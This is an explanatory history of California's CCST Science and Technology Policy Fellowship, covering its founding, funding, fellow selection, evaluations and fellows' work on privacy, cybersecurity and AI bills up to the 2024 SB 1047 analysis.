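# The California Council on Science and Technology Policy Fellowship and its work on technology, privacy and AI bills

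## How the fellowship began, 2008 to 2014

The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST) Policy Fellowship places people with doctorates in science, engineering and related fields in California's state government for a year. CCST, a nonpartisan nonprofit, chooses, trains and pays the fellows, who do the same work as other staff. The program matters to technology law because legislative staff study bills and write the analyses that members have when they vote, and few of those staff are scientists. In 2024 a serving fellow co-wrote the Assembly committee analysis of SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models.

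CCST dates from 1988, when the legislature passed a resolution asking the heads of the University of California, Stanford, Caltech, the University of Southern California and the California State University to set up a body to advise the state on science and technology. The California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill AB573* (2009), which later made the fellowship lawful, recounts this history. The universities organized CCST as a nonprofit, and CCST describes itself as modeled on the National Academies, which advise the federal government. CCST was created at the legislature's request but is not part of it, which became awkward when CCST wanted to pay people to work on bills.

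### How a California bill moves

Members of the Assembly and the Senate introduce thousands of bills a year, according to the California Budget & Policy Center's *How California Policies Are Made*. AB 573 is a good example of the route a bill takes because nothing went wrong with it. The dates and votes come from the California Legislature's *Complete Bill History* (2009).

Assembly member Anthony Portantino introduced AB 573 on February 25, 2009. A new bill goes first to one or more policy committees, each with its own subject, and a committee can pass it, pass it with amendments, hold it or vote it down. The Higher Education Committee, which Portantino chaired, passed the bill 9 to 0 in May, and the Rules Committee passed it 8 to 0 in June. Bills that would cost the state money also go to a fiscal committee, but AB 573 skipped that step. The full Assembly approved it 78 to 0 on June 3.

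The other chamber then repeats the process. A Senate committee passed AB 573 by 5 to 0, and the full Senate passed it by 34 to 0. If the Senate had changed the text, the Assembly would have had to vote again to accept the changes. *How a Bill Becomes Law* (Micheli, 2023) calls this a concurrence vote. The governor generally has 12 days to act on a bill, but has longer for the many bills that arrive at the end of the session. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed AB 573 on August 5. According to the California State Capitol Museum's *Life Cycle of a Bill*, the legislature has 60 days to override a veto, which requires a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

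Staff do much of the work behind those votes. A committee consultant is a policy specialist who studies the bills that come to a committee and advises its members. The staff of a personal office work for one elected member. When that member writes a bill, someone in the office "staffs" it, guiding it through drafting, negotiation and hearings. A fellow in training, writing for CCST, described this job as bringing together people with a stake in the subject and listening to them. Fellows work in both committee and personal offices.

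Committee staff publish a bill analysis before each hearing. It explains how the bill would change current law, gives background and usually lists supporters and opponents, according to the California Energy Commission's *Overview of Legislative Process*. The Assembly Committee on Higher Education's *Bill Analysis* (2009) of AB 573, prepared by Sandra Fried, is typical. In four pages, it describes the bill's provisions and existing law, reports no cost to the state, covers the questions the bill raised, and lists six supporters and no opponents.

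Members rely on these documents because they have little time for anything else. For *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023) interviewed 24 legislators, staff and outside experts in 2019 and 2021 about how research reaches California health policy. One interviewee said that hearings take up 25 to 30 bills at a time. Interviewees thought that nonpartisan research had the most influence in the policy committees, but they also complained that political leaders appoint the committee staff, that analyses carry partisan recommendations, and that chairs tell members how to vote. A research staffer with a social science degree said lobbyists were "really helpful" because staff cannot use research they cannot digest. Another interviewee said that almost nobody on the committee staff had a scientific background and called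 the science fellows an advantage.

That study is independent of CCST, but it covered health policy and may not describe the committees that handle technology. In *Science Policy Fellowships Making Major Impact*, in Issues in Science and Technology, a former Assembly member with a doctorate in astrophysics gave a similar account of the environmental committee he had chaired, saying its staff knew environmental law well but were not scientists. He employed eight fellows over the years and supports the program.

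### The founders, the money and the gift law

Most of what is known about the founding comes from people who ran or backed the fellowship. The fullest account is *15 Years of California's Science & Technology Policy Fellowship*, published in 2025 in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology. Its five authors include Bruce Alberts, who helped start the program, a former chief executive of CCST, a former fellow who became its interim chief executive, and its director of communications. Their account is more reliable on who did what than on how well the program went. The closest thing to an independent record is a pair of legislative staff analyses of AB 573, which deal with money and legal terms.

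In the 1980s, the National Science Foundation paid to place scientists with state legislators until the money dwindled, according to CCST's *Elements of a Successful Science and Technology Policy Fellowship Program* (2016). CCST first proposed its own version in 2003, called California Science and Technology Experts in Residence, or CASTER. It was modeled on the congressional fellowship of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which by 2009 had been placing scientists with the US Congress for 35 years. California copied that fellowship's central arrangement, in which an outside body pays the fellow and the host office directs the fellow's work.

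Alberts and colleagues credit the California program to several people and name three. Susan Hackwood, a former engineering dean, was CCST's executive director. Mary Maxon worked at the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a private funder of science and CCST's main funder. Alberts, a biochemist and former president of the National Academy of Sciences, sat on the boards of both CCST and the foundation, and supported the idea at the foundation.

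The Moore Foundation assembled a coalition of donors and gave what Alberts and colleagues describe as a five-year matching grant of $3.5 million. The foundation's grant record, *CCST Science and Technology Fellows Program for the California Legislature*, lists $3.85 million, awarded in July 2008 for 67 months. The larger sum may have covered some of the preparation before the first fellows arrived. The Heising-Simons Foundation added $1 million the same year. The total budget was $7.2 million over six years, one to set up the program and five to run it, so Moore contributed roughly half.

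In 2008 CCST also formed an advisory committee of ten people from universities, industry, philanthropy and government. Some had worked with AAAS in Washington, and others had enough standing in California to get a hearing at the Capitol. Their help was needed because, according to Alberts and colleagues, legislators tended to see scientists as arrogant and narrow-minded, and some answered the proposal with words to the effect of "We don't want scientists coming in to tell us what to do." The committee's members eased tensions and looked for benefits both sides could see. They found a few legislators willing to take a fellow and judge for themselves, rather than trying to win over the whole legislature. Legislators who had hosted fellows later made the case for the fellowship to funders.

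State ethics law was a separate obstacle. With some listed exceptions, California's legislative code of ethics forbids legislators and their employees to accept any payment, reward or gift from anyone but the state for help with legislation. A scientist's year of free work could count as a gift. AB 573 exempted the fellows' services if a legislative rules committee approved how CCST selected fellows and CCST signed an agreement binding the fellows to the legislature's standards of conduct and its rules on disclosing financial interests.

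Fried wrote in her analysis that CCST would pay the fellows, the legislator or committee would supervise them, and the legislature would ultimately set the rules. She also noted that the program would be the first of its kind in any state legislature, and that California had never before let people it did not pay act as legislative staff. The second precedent is more significant because private foundations would be funding people who help write state law. The safeguards were the agreement on conduct and supervision by the host office.

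The Senate Committee on Rules' *Bill Analysis* (2009) lists eleven supporters and no opponents, though the supporters included CCST itself and four of the university institutions behind it. The unanimous votes seem inconsistent with the story of hostile legislators. Most likely, members were willing to let colleagues have a free fellow even if they did not want one in their own offices.

### Choosing the fellows

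CCST announced the program on March 25, 2009, more than four months before the governor signed AB 573, and made placements conditional on the bill. The announcement, preserved in a message forwarded by Sislian (2009), *Science and Technology Policy Fellowship*, invited applications from people with a doctorate in the physical, biological or social sciences, and from engineers with a master's degree and three years' experience. Today all applicants need a doctorate or its equivalent. The base stipend was $45,000, within the range of legislative staff pay, according to *New Science and Technology Policy Fellowship Opportunity!* (2009), a notice on a campus blog.

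Alberts and colleagues acknowledge that the first selections went partly wrong. CCST judged applicants almost entirely on academic achievement, including how many papers they had published and where, and how well they could explain and defend their research. The interviews came to resemble short doctoral oral exams. The fellows chosen this way were excellent scientists, but a few had trouble settling in at the Capitol, where they had to make quick judgments with little information and constantly change priorities. They also had to cover subjects they had never studied, take direction from staff and legislators, and hear out political views they disagreed with.

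Over the first five years CCST changed both the selection committee and its methods. Applicants now write a personal statement about their motives, in which the selectors look for humility, curiosity and self-awareness. Interviewers ask how candidates have behaved, or would behave, in particular situations. By 2016 current and former fellows and legislative staff were taking part in the interviews. The selectors now judge candidates on five criteria, in this order:

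1. leadership potential
2. communication and collaboration
3. commitment to the mission
4. ability to benefit from the fellowship
5. scientific and technical abilities

Science comes last partly because every candidate has an advanced degree and the written application usually makes their scientific record clear, so an interview about it would reveal little. It also comes last because the difficulties of those early fellows had nothing to do with weak science. Alberts and colleagues believe the new order was key to winning legislators' approval and, eventually, state money. That is plausible, but they don't compare fellows chosen under the old and new criteria.

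Because of this order, CCST chooses adaptable people with scientific training and does not promise a host office an expert in the subject of its bills. In its 2026 advertisement on a jobs site, CCST tells applicants that the work may relate directly to their doctorate or involve completely new topics, so a fellow who works on an AI bill does not need to have studied computer science.

### The training month and the first classes

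The year begins with a month of training in Sacramento, which fellows call "boot camp." As CCST described it in 2016, the course assumes no knowledge of the state's history, the legislative process or the culture of the Capitol. Fellows learn how an idea becomes a bill, how to analyze a bill, the legislative deadlines, and the unwritten rules that staff are expected to know. One exercise turns the legislative calendar into a game. CCST staff, academics, former fellows and policy professionals teach the course.

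Alberts and colleagues also describe lessons in communicating science and a budget simulation in which fellows decide how to spend the state's money and defend the trade-offs. Fellows tour the Sacramento–San Joaquin River Delta to learn how the state's water system works, and they visit a prison and talk with people held there. The simulation and the visits seem to belong at least partly to the seminars that continue through the year. CCST's 2016 outline of the curriculum mentions neither, so they may be later additions. Alumni mentoring began with the 2017 class, lessons on the executive branch became standard in 2019, and former fellows have led the training sessions only since about 2023.

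Fellows then interview with the offices that want one, fellows and offices rank each other, and CCST makes the assignments, taking into account what it calls "political realities." Each fellow gets a mentor, usually the supervisor or chief of staff in the host office. Fellows start work there around December and stay until the end of the following October, long enough to follow one year's bills from introduction to the governor's desk. A legislative session lasts two years, and CCST has considered a two-year fellowship, but as of 2016 it lacked the money.

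The first class of ten fellows began training on November 2, 2009. One of them had earned her doctorate in the laboratory of the evolutionary biologist Jonathan Eisen, who mentioned her in *Can you apply the laws of science to the science of laws?* (Eisen, 2010), a blog post sharing the call for the second class. Later classes stayed at about ten, typically with five fellows in each chamber. By the end of the program's sixth year, 59 fellows had completed it.

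The early fellows highlighted in CCST's publications came mostly from the life sciences and engineering. Mark Elsesser, a chemical engineer in the 2013 class, worked in the personal office of Assembly member Ken Cooley. Others from the first six classes worked for the Senate's health and environmental quality committees, the Assembly's committee on water, parks and wildlife, and the Senate Office of Research, where Malaika Singleton studied criminal justice. Host offices could assign fellows any subject, scientific or not. By CCST's count, they worked on hundreds of bills, on subjects from energy and health to prisons and professional licensing. CCST named privacy among the technical subjects that state legislators face in its 2016 report, but did not include it in the report's list of what fellows had worked on. A longer list, in a brochure CCST produced after it had trained 69 fellows,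 also omits privacy.

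## State money, the executive branch and the evidence of effect, 2014 to 2023

The Moore Foundation's first grant to CCST ended in early 2014. The foundation's records show a second grant of $1,149,000 over 38 months, which provided about half as much per year as the first. None of its five later grants to CCST exceeded $460,000. Other donors filled some of the gap. The Hewlett Foundation's *California Council on Science and Technology* records $250,000 for the fellowship in November 2015, enough for one year's support. A brochure from about 2017, in which CCST thanked its major donors, names seven foundations and nine individuals or couples, including Bruce Alberts.

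In a legal memo for prospective funders, published by CCST (2015), two law firms reported that only about a third of the offices that applied for a fellow got one. To keep donors interested, CCST's advisory committee met each year from 2014 at the Moore Foundation, and serving fellows then told the funders about their work over lunch. Alberts and colleagues, in Issues in Science and Technology, call these stories the "secret sauce" of their fundraising. But CCST wanted an endowment, whose investment returns would pay for fellows every year, and it eventually turned to the state for most of the money.

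### The state's $31.5 million

According to Alberts and colleagues, the state gave the program $11.5 million in 2019, $10 million in 2022 and another $10 million in June 2023, which completed a $30 million endowment. Those payments total $31.5 million, and the endowment also includes some of the Moore Foundation's money, so at least $1.5 million of the state's money probably went to something else, most likely the larger classes that CCST began taking in 2019.

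Bill Quirk, an astrophysicist and former Assembly member, gave a rounder figure in Issues in Science and Technology, writing that he persuaded the legislature and Governor Gavin Newsom to contribute $30 million, though he left office in 2022, before the last payment. Both accounts come from supporters of the program, and neither cites a budget act.

State budget documents help explain the timing. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the legislature on the budget, counted a surplus of $21.5 billion for 2019–20. The state used $9 billion of it to pay down debts and liabilities, spent $6.5 billion on one-time items, committed $4 billion to new continuing programs and put the rest in reserves. Continuing programs need money every year, even if a recession eliminates the surplus. According to the California State Association of Counties (2019), the governor and legislature kept most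 new spending to one-time or limited-term items so that the budget would still balance in later years.

This rule excludes ordinary fellowships. An endowment gets around the problem because the state pays once and the fund pays from then on. CCST made that argument to the legislature, but Alberts and colleagues say that even with it and ten years of goodwill, state money was hard to get. The $11.5 million was less than 0.2% of the state's one-time spending that year.

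The surplus explains the 2019 payment better than the 2023 one. According to the California Senate Republican Caucus' *2025-26 Budget Act Highlights & Analysis* (2025), a partisan document, "massive deficits" returned in 2023–24, the budget year that began just after the final payment. By then the endowment was already two-thirds funded, which may have made it easier to ask for the rest.

The number of fellows that $30 million can support depends on how much CCST can withdraw each year without the fund losing value to inflation. The rates below are illustrative. The last column uses a cost of $144,000 per fellow, which is the program's original $7.2 million budget divided by the 50 fellows it was meant to cover.

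| Yearly withdrawal | Income | Per fellow, with ten fellows | Fellows at $144,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $900,000 | $90,000 | 6 |
| 4% | $1,200,000 | $120,000 | 8 |
| 5% | $1,500,000 | $150,000 | 10 |

UCSB GradPost, a university news site for graduate students, gave the base salary as $64,480 in January 2023, so ten fellows would earn about $645,000 a year. At 4%, the endowment would cover these salaries and leave about $555,000 for health insurance, relocation, recruitment, training and the CCST staff who run the program. The $144,000 figure includes those costs and a year of preparation, but it is in 2009 to 2014 prices, so a fellow may well cost more today. CCST promises "up to" ten endowed fellows, and on these figures it would probably need a good return or other income to fund all ten.

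A full class has about 15 to 17 fellows. CCST relies mainly on philanthropic donors for the remaining five to seven.

### Fellows in the executive branch

CCST first placed a fellow outside the legislature in February 2014, at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to CCST's timeline, this was a pilot with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. In 2019, CCST raised the number of fellows from 10 to 15 and placed several in the executive branch. Placements in 2022 included the Natural Resources Agency and the Air Resources Board, according to Cause IQ's *Program areas at California Council on Science and Technology*, which reproduces CCST's description of its year. Agencies like these write the regulations that put a law into practice, so fellows could now work on a policy after the legislature had passed it.

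Some legislators objected, asking how fellows would handle confidential information and how the two branches, which are often at odds, would stay independent of each other. For example, a fellow at an agency might know that the agency plans to urge the governor to veto a bill that a friend from the same class is staffing in the legislature. The two would have trained together for a month and might also meet at the program's weekly seminars. CCST said in 2016 that some of these seminars consisted entirely of confidential discussions among fellows.

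Alberts and colleagues call firewalls between the branches "imperative" but do not describe any. They say policymakers had come to trust the fellows by 2019. They mention no leaks, though few people would hear about one.

The law did not address executive-branch placements until four years later, as AB 573 had dealt only with the legislature. The California Legislature's *California Council on Science and Technology Policy Fellows* (2023), also known as SB 698, made clear that a fellow's services to an executive agency are not a gift to its officials or outside pay for them, and that fellows are not civil servants. The conditions match those of AB 573, except that CCST makes its agreement with the agency instead of with a legislative rules committee. The act describes most of these provisions as restating existing law, which implies that the earlier placements had been lawful. Nobody seems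 to have expected a dispute over the bill, since the California State Assembly's *Agenda* (2023) for a June committee hearing put it on the consent calendar, the list of bills that a committee expects to pass without debate.

### What the evaluations can show

The Moore Foundation's first funding agreement required regular evaluations, and CCST hired outside consultants to carry them out over the program's first decade. The consultants tried to learn whether fellows' technical advice had affected the approval, improvement or rejection of bills. They interviewed current and former fellows, legislative staff, program staff, and members of the selection and advisory committees. They also read program files and watched selection interviews. The full evaluations do not appear to be public, so outsiders must rely on CCST's summaries.

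Alberts and colleagues say that the evaluations demonstrated the program's "value and effectiveness" to funders. But in 2016 CCST wrote that it was difficult to quantify whether the fellows had made the legislature better informed, and that any attempt would be "highly subjective" because most bills have both supporters and detractors. CCST instead counted what fellows put in, such as their hours and the number of bills they worked on, as well as how many offices asked for a fellow and how many asked again. Repeat requests are decent evidence that offices like having fellows, but weaker evidence that fellows improve laws, because an office with a fellow also gets a free member of staff.

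The best-known numbers come from a survey of 67 former fellows after the program's first decade. In it, 89% reported that their office had changed course after they gave input on an incorrect technical interpretation, and 56% said this happened weekly or monthly. The program had roughly 100 alumni by then, based on about ten fellows per class, so the survey covered about two-thirds of them.

These answers show that most of the fellows surveyed felt their offices listened to them, which matters because some members had not wanted scientists there at all. But fellows were assessing their own work, in some cases years later, and the 89% would include anyone who remembered a single occasion. The published figures do not show whether the hosts remembered the same events, whether the fellow was right, or whether the correction changed a bill. They also do not show what would have happened without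 the fellow. Another staff member, an agency expert or a lobbyist for the other side might have caught the same mistake.

About two-thirds of the offices that applied for a fellow did not get one, and CCST could have used them as a comparison group to help answer that last question. An evaluator could have tracked similar bills through offices with and without fellows and counted the technical errors that remained. The comparison would be imperfect because CCST did not assign fellows at random, but it would be better evidence than the fellows' recollections.

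Individual cases can be more convincing than the survey. In Issues in Science and Technology, Quirk describes a bill to ban certain chemicals from cosmetics, which came to his environmental committee. Fellows found that the European Union already had standards that met the safety advocates' demands and had worked with manufacturers on complying with them. The bill was then amended to adopt the European standards, and Quirk says that US manufacturers later decided to use them nationwide. This case plausibly links a specific finding to a specific change in a bill, but it is only one success, chosen by a supporter.

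### Where fellows go afterward

CCST also hoped that fellows would stay in government and bring scientific habits with them. Alberts and colleagues report that, as of 2024, roughly 84% of alumni worked in policy-related careers, with 36% in California state government and 48% in "adjacent roles in Sacramento." The second description can't be quite right, because the total would then exclude those of Quirk's former fellows who work at New York's state energy authority and the US State Department. The 48% probably covers many kinds of policy jobs, wherever they are.

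"Policy-related" is also a loose term. In 2016 CCST put 70% of its first 59 fellows, or about 41 people, in that category. Its breakdown has only 36 in government, nongovernmental policy jobs and scientific societies, so the 70% must include some people with other kinds of jobs. The same breakdown has 24 fellows, about 40%, working for the state. CCST often says that the state has hired more than half of its fellows, which is consistent with the lower figures because it includes people who have since left state jobs.

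Thirty-six percent of 172 fellows is about 60 people with doctorates in state government, a substantial number for a program of this size. Some of them might have worked there without the fellowship, since CCST selects applicants who want to work in policy.

### Copies in other states

In February 2017, CCST used money from the Moore and Simons foundations to give planning grants to nine states that were considering a fellowship. The National Conference of State Legislatures' *State Science Policy Fellowship Programs* (2024) listed 11 programs as of December 2024, including California's. Like California, Connecticut, Idaho, New Jersey, New York and Virginia place fellows in both the legislative and executive branches, though Virginia's fellows stay only 12 weeks. CCST alumni helped with fellowship efforts in Idaho, Washington and Massachusetts, but only Idaho's program is on the list.

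The other programs differ in who pays and where the fellows work. New York's two-year fellowship began with $5 million from the Simons Foundation and $500,000 from the Moore Foundation, according to the Rockefeller Institute of Government's *Second cohort of Science Policy Fellows will serve in key advisory roles*. The same piece describes California's program as the most prominent of its kind. New Jersey's legislature funds its program through a line in the annual budget, according to NCSL. The state's utility regulator also helps pay for the program and hosts four of the seven fellows in the 2025–26 class announced in Rutgers University's *Eagleton Science Fellows to Help New Jersey Officials Develop Evidence-Based Public Policy*.

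Fellows in Missouri and West Virginia work outside legislators' offices and answer legislators' questions with short research notes. An account of these programs published by the Kentucky Legislature in June 2025 describes the notes as publicly available, so a lobbyist or reporter can read a fellow's advice and dispute it. Most of what California fellows tell legislators is not made public.

### The objection to donor-paid staff

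That privacy makes the source of the fellowship's funding more important. AB 573 exempted the fellows from a gift rule that exists because people who pay for help with legislation may want something in return. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website, criticizes the fellowship's lead donor, the Moore Foundation, for supporting environmental groups that the site calls "hostile to energy production, logging, and mining." Fellows have worked on climate, oil and gas bills, and a skeptic could ask whether the foundation's interests influenced that work. A skeptic could ask the same about technology bills, because the foundation's wealth began as Intel stock. But no critic seems to have made either charge against CCST's fellowship in print.

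The lawyers' memo from CCST contains the fullest reply. According to the memo, donors fund the program as a whole, take no part in choosing fellows, and don't know at the time they give which offices will get a fellow. The legislature decides where fellows work and on what, and CCST publishes its funding in its annual report. The memo also describes a 1995 case with much weaker separation between funder and legislator, in which the California Veterinary Medical Association asked whether it could pay one of its own members to work for a legislator for a year. The state's ethics regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, found that this would not be a gift to the legislator if the association followed the rules for gifts to a public agency.

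The Fair Political Practices Commission (2008) also considered CCST's plan, in informal advice to John Garamendi, who had helped create CCST as a state senator. It found that a fellow's services were not a gift to the legislator, but that a legislator who hosted a fellow would have to report the payments publicly within 30 days of their reaching $5,000 in a calendar year. At the original stipend of $45,000, every full-year placement would pass that threshold.

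These safeguards make it very hard for a donor to buy help with a particular bill. They are less effective against a donor who expects scientists on staff to move policy in the donor's preferred direction. In CCST's brochure, a Moore Foundation program director tells other funders that there is "an advantage to supporting smarter policies in California," mentions energy and climate, and calls the program "a huge bang for the buck." Serving fellows also meet their funders at the lunches, although CCST advises other states to maintain "a clear separation between donors and fellowship activities."

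The lawyers faced a version of this problem in federal law, which taxes private foundations on money they spend to influence legislation. They acknowledged that, without an exception, grants for fellows who formulate bills would probably count as such spending. They relied on an exception for technical help that a government body has requested in writing, and argued that the 1988 resolution and AB 573 together amount to a standing request. They called this argument "compelling (though untested)."

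The endowment has since weakened the objection. Most of its money came from the state, and a donor has no hold over a fellow whose salary comes from a fund that is already fully funded. CCST still pays for five to seven fellows mainly with donations, and protecting them from donor influence still depends on CCST keeping donors separate from placements.

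## Fellows and former fellows on privacy and technology bills, 2016 to 2023

CCST's lists of its early fellows' work don't mention privacy, but in December 2016 a fellow named Jen Chase joined the Privacy Committee, which hears most of the Assembly's privacy bills. Chase was a cell biologist who had studied the genes that control how stem cells make blood. Her year is the best-documented case of a fellow learning technology law from scratch, because she wrote about it at the time and signed a bill analysis that is still public.

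Most fellows' work is harder to trace. The official history of a California bill names the legislator who wrote it, and each analysis names the consultant who prepared it, but neither names the aide who staffed the bill. A fellow in a legislator's personal office can therefore spend months on a bill without appearing in its history. It is just as easy to give a fellow too much credit by assuming they worked on everything the host office handled.

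### A biologist at the Privacy Committee

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection handles many subjects besides privacy. Its *2017-2018 Legislative Summary* (2019) lists bills on drones, net neutrality, online bots, self-storage units, autographed memorabilia and the sale of cats and dogs. Over those two years the committee received 119 bills and heard 102, and 57 became law. The summary names only two consultants. If the committee also had two in 2017, Chase was a third person reading the bills, a big addition to the staff.

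She spent her first couple of months reading about cybersecurity, drones and internet-connected devices, and researching ideas for bills. She wrote for CCST in June 2017 that information technology turned out to have as much jargon as molecular biology, and she made a spreadsheet to keep track of the acronyms. Fellows have time for this because members introduce many of their bills in February, and a committee normally has to wait about a month before hearing a new one. A fellow who starts in December therefore has roughly three months to prepare before the hectic months of March and April.

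Her doctorate had not prepared her for the subject. She had looked for the genes that healthy blood production depends on, so that new leukemia drugs would not damage them. CCST's *Life Before #CAleg* (2017) traces her ease with unfamiliar subjects to a period of study in Spain at age 20, when she missed flights and bus connections on the way and had to find a hotel by herself. That fits how CCST chooses fellows, since it puts adaptability ahead of technical skill.

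When a bill arrived, Chase asked what it did, what its author meant it to do, what current law was, and how the bill would change it. The first two questions are separate because a bill's wording may not achieve what its author wants. She then talked to the author's office and to groups with a stake in the bill, which helped shape her analysis. She saw her job as helping to ensure that any bill leaving the committee was "technically sound and thoroughly analyzed" before members voted on it.

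### Her analysis of AB 364

The analysis that carries her name concerns AB 364, a bill by Ed Chau, the committee's chair. CalMatters' *AB 364* (2017), an entry in the news organization's database of state legislation, reproduces the analysis with the bill's text and history. Chau wanted the Governor's Office of Business and Economic Development (GO-Biz) to commission a study of California's cybersecurity industry by July 1, 2018. The researchers would count companies and jobs, measure what the industry added to the economy, and gather data on why firms had trouble hiring.

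Chau amended the bill eight days before its first hearing. The original text called for the industry's "direct and indirect economic impact" without specifying how to measure it. The new text listed the measures, including gross domestic product, average salaries and taxes paid, and made clear that government and military employers counted too. Nobody recorded who asked for these changes, though a scientist reading the first version might well have done so.

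Chase's analysis follows her questions fairly closely. She set out what the study had to contain, quoted Chau's reasons for wanting it, and described GO-Biz's existing duties. She then collected evidence that attacks were increasing and trained workers were scarce. Data breaches had risen by 40% in 2016, and a job-tracking website had estimated more than 45,000 cybersecurity openings in California in a year. Her most useful source was a 2016 study of San Diego, which showed that such a study was feasible and what the state would get from one. It had found more than 10,000 cybersecurity workers in the city and estimated that they contributed $1.9 billion to the economy.

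The analysis is clear and well organized, but a reader would not guess that a scientist wrote it. Chase quoted a research firm's forecast that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion a year by 2021, without discussing how the firm arrived at that number. She listed no opponents and gave no arguments against the bill. The only supporter she listed was the Internet Association, a trade group for internet companies. The chair she worked for had written the bill, which is routine in the legislature but gives a consultant little reason to look for problems.

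The deadline for the study in AB 364 was a problem. The Privacy Committee passed the bill 10 to 0 on March 28, 2017, and it went to the Appropriations Committee, the Assembly's fiscal committee. Another consultant there, Jessica Peters, reported that GO-Biz expected the study to take at least 18 months. A bill signed that fall would normally have taken effect on January 1, 2018, six months before the deadline. Peters estimated the cost at $400,000 to $500,000, warned that rushing would probably increase it, and suggested a later date.

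Chase had given the cost as "unknown" and had not questioned the deadline. The missing cost estimate means little, because costs are the fiscal committee's job. Missing the deadline problem is a fairer criticism, because the bill's wording defeated its purpose by making the study due a year too early.

Chau never changed the date. The Appropriations Committee put AB 364 on its suspense file, a list of costly bills that it considers as a group, and held it there on May 26. The bill formally died on January 31, 2018. Techwire's *Legislature did really well on tech bills in 2017, caucus leader says* (2017) reported that Chau had vowed to bring the study back, but the Privacy Committee's list of bills for 2018 does not include a new version.

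### The bill she staffed

Chase also staffed a bill for Chau, which took her into his personal office. She had examined other people's bills in the committee, and now she had to negotiate for one herself. She wrote that she quickly learned whom to talk to. She did not name the bill or say what compromises Chau made.

AB 364 is the obvious candidate, though the dates count against it. The idea came from Chau rather than an outside group, and he introduced the bill two months after Chase arrived, when she had been reading about cybersecurity and researching bill ideas. But CCST published her account on June 20, almost four weeks after the Appropriations Committee had stopped AB 364, and in it she was still waiting to see whether "any of the bills I am staffing" would survive and reach the governor. She may have written the piece earlier or staffed more than one bill. The committee's list includes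 seven other bills that Chau introduced in 2017, on subjects such as marijuana advertising, political fraud online and data breaches at businesses that run critical infrastructure.

One of those seven, AB 375, was an internet privacy bill that stalled in 2017. In June 2018 the legislature passed a rewritten version as the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives people rights over the data that companies hold about them and became the state's best-known privacy law. Chase's fellowship had ended about eight months earlier, and there is no evidence that she worked on either version, so the Privacy Committee's achievements are a poor measure of her own work that year.

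### Other fellows with technology assignments

It would also be a mistake to infer from John Thompson's placement that he worked on technology bills. Mace (2016) introduced him as a materials scientist who had studied metal alloys with experiments on the International Space Station and would work for Assembly member Jay Obernolte. Obernolte owned a video game company, later sat on the Privacy Committee, and then led a task force on AI in the US House of Representatives.

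*Farewell, CCST Science Fellows!*, by two of Thompson's classmates, mentions only one of his assignments, on daylight saving time (Berry and Nepomuceno, 2016). He studied its history, the state and federal rules, and its possible effects on health, energy use and public safety. He surely did other work, since the ten fellows in that class guided 40 bills through the legislature and analyzed 79. Fellows averaged about eight analyses each, and presumably more for those in committees, so Chase most likely wrote several besides the one on AB 364.

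Two members of the 2018 class had clearer links to science and technology policy, according to an account the class wrote for CCST (2019). Jeffery Song, a fellow with the Senate's transportation and housing committee, staffed an informational hearing on California's regulations for automated vehicles. Legislators question agencies and experts at such hearings but do not vote on bills, so Song was helping them oversee rules rather than write a law. He then took a research post in a program on the future of transport at the University of California, Davis.

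Sandra Nakagawa, in the Assembly Judiciary Committee, worked with its chair, Mark Stone, on AB 2192, which provides open access to research articles paid for by the state. The governor signed it. Her class cited the bill as an example of fellows suggesting new laws, and credited her academic background with helping her bring the interested groups together. Her doctorate helped because anyone who has done academic research knows how journals restrict access to articles. But AB 2192 concerns scientific publishing, which is at the edge of technology law, and her advantage would have been much smaller on a bill about data brokers or facial recognition.

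### From the legislature to AI advocacy

Landon Klein, a neuroscientist from the University of California, San Diego, was also a fellow with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. He then became a consultant to the Privacy Committee. *Landon Klein*, a biography on the Family Online Safety Institute's website, gives his title there as senior consultant. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Landon Klein*, he rose to principal consultant and then joined the institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, as its director of US policy.

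Neither biography is dated. Klein is not on the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff list for the 2017–18 session or the one in its *2023 Legislative Bill Summary* (2023), which the committee completed after its chair changed that November. His time as a consultant therefore probably fell between those two lists. The year of his fellowship is harder to determine.

Both biographies list data privacy, surveillance, cybersecurity, social media and AI as subjects he covered as a Privacy Committee consultant. For his fellowship, they name only the host committee, and they don't connect him with any particular bill in either role. His career is good evidence that a fellowship can lead a neuroscientist into technology policy, but not that a fellow changed a privacy law.

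AI became a regular part of the committee's work over this period. The 2017–18 summary has no category for AI, but in 2023 the committee received three bills and three resolutions on it. One of the bills, AB 302, became law and requires an inventory of the high-risk automated decision systems that state agencies use. A much broader bill on automated decision tools, AB 331, stopped in the Appropriations Committee, as AB 364 had. Klein may have left before the committee received any of these measures.

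Two of the 2023 resolutions drew on the work of Klein's next employer, the Future of Life Institute. One expressed support for the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a conference the institute organized in 2017. The other urged the federal government to impose a six-month moratorium on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The institute had called for a pause of the same length in an open letter in March 2023. Neither resolution would have been binding, and the one on the moratorium was still in the Privacy Committee when the year's summary came out. There is no sign that Klein had a part in either, but the institute's ideas were already circulating at the Capitol.

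Klein went from weighing what advocates send in, as a consultant, to trying to persuade consultants and legislators, as a policy director. Former consultants are valuable to a campaign group because they know what staff need, when they need it, and how short it has to be. Money given to put neutral scientific advice inside the legislature can therefore end up training advocates, though Klein did work for the state as a consultant first.

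Klein may since have left or changed roles. His own page still calls him director of US policy, but the Future of Life Institute's *Michael Kleinman* lists Kleinman, who previously worked on AI policy at Meta, as head of US policy. Kleinman was still using that title on November 5, 2026, in a statement on the midterm elections that is listed among the related posts on the institute's *Head of US Policy on the White House AI legislative recommendations* (2026). Either the institute has both posts or Klein's page is out of date.

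## Fellows and the frontier AI bills, 2024 to 2026

The best-documented work by a fellow on AI law concerns SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener wrote in 2024 to regulate the most expensive AI models. The bill passed the Senate 32 to 1 and went to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Slater Sharp, a fellow, and Josh Tosney, the committee's chief consultant, signed the committee's analysis for the June 18 hearing, *SB 1047* (2024). The analysis is 36 pages long, partly because it reprints much of the bill.

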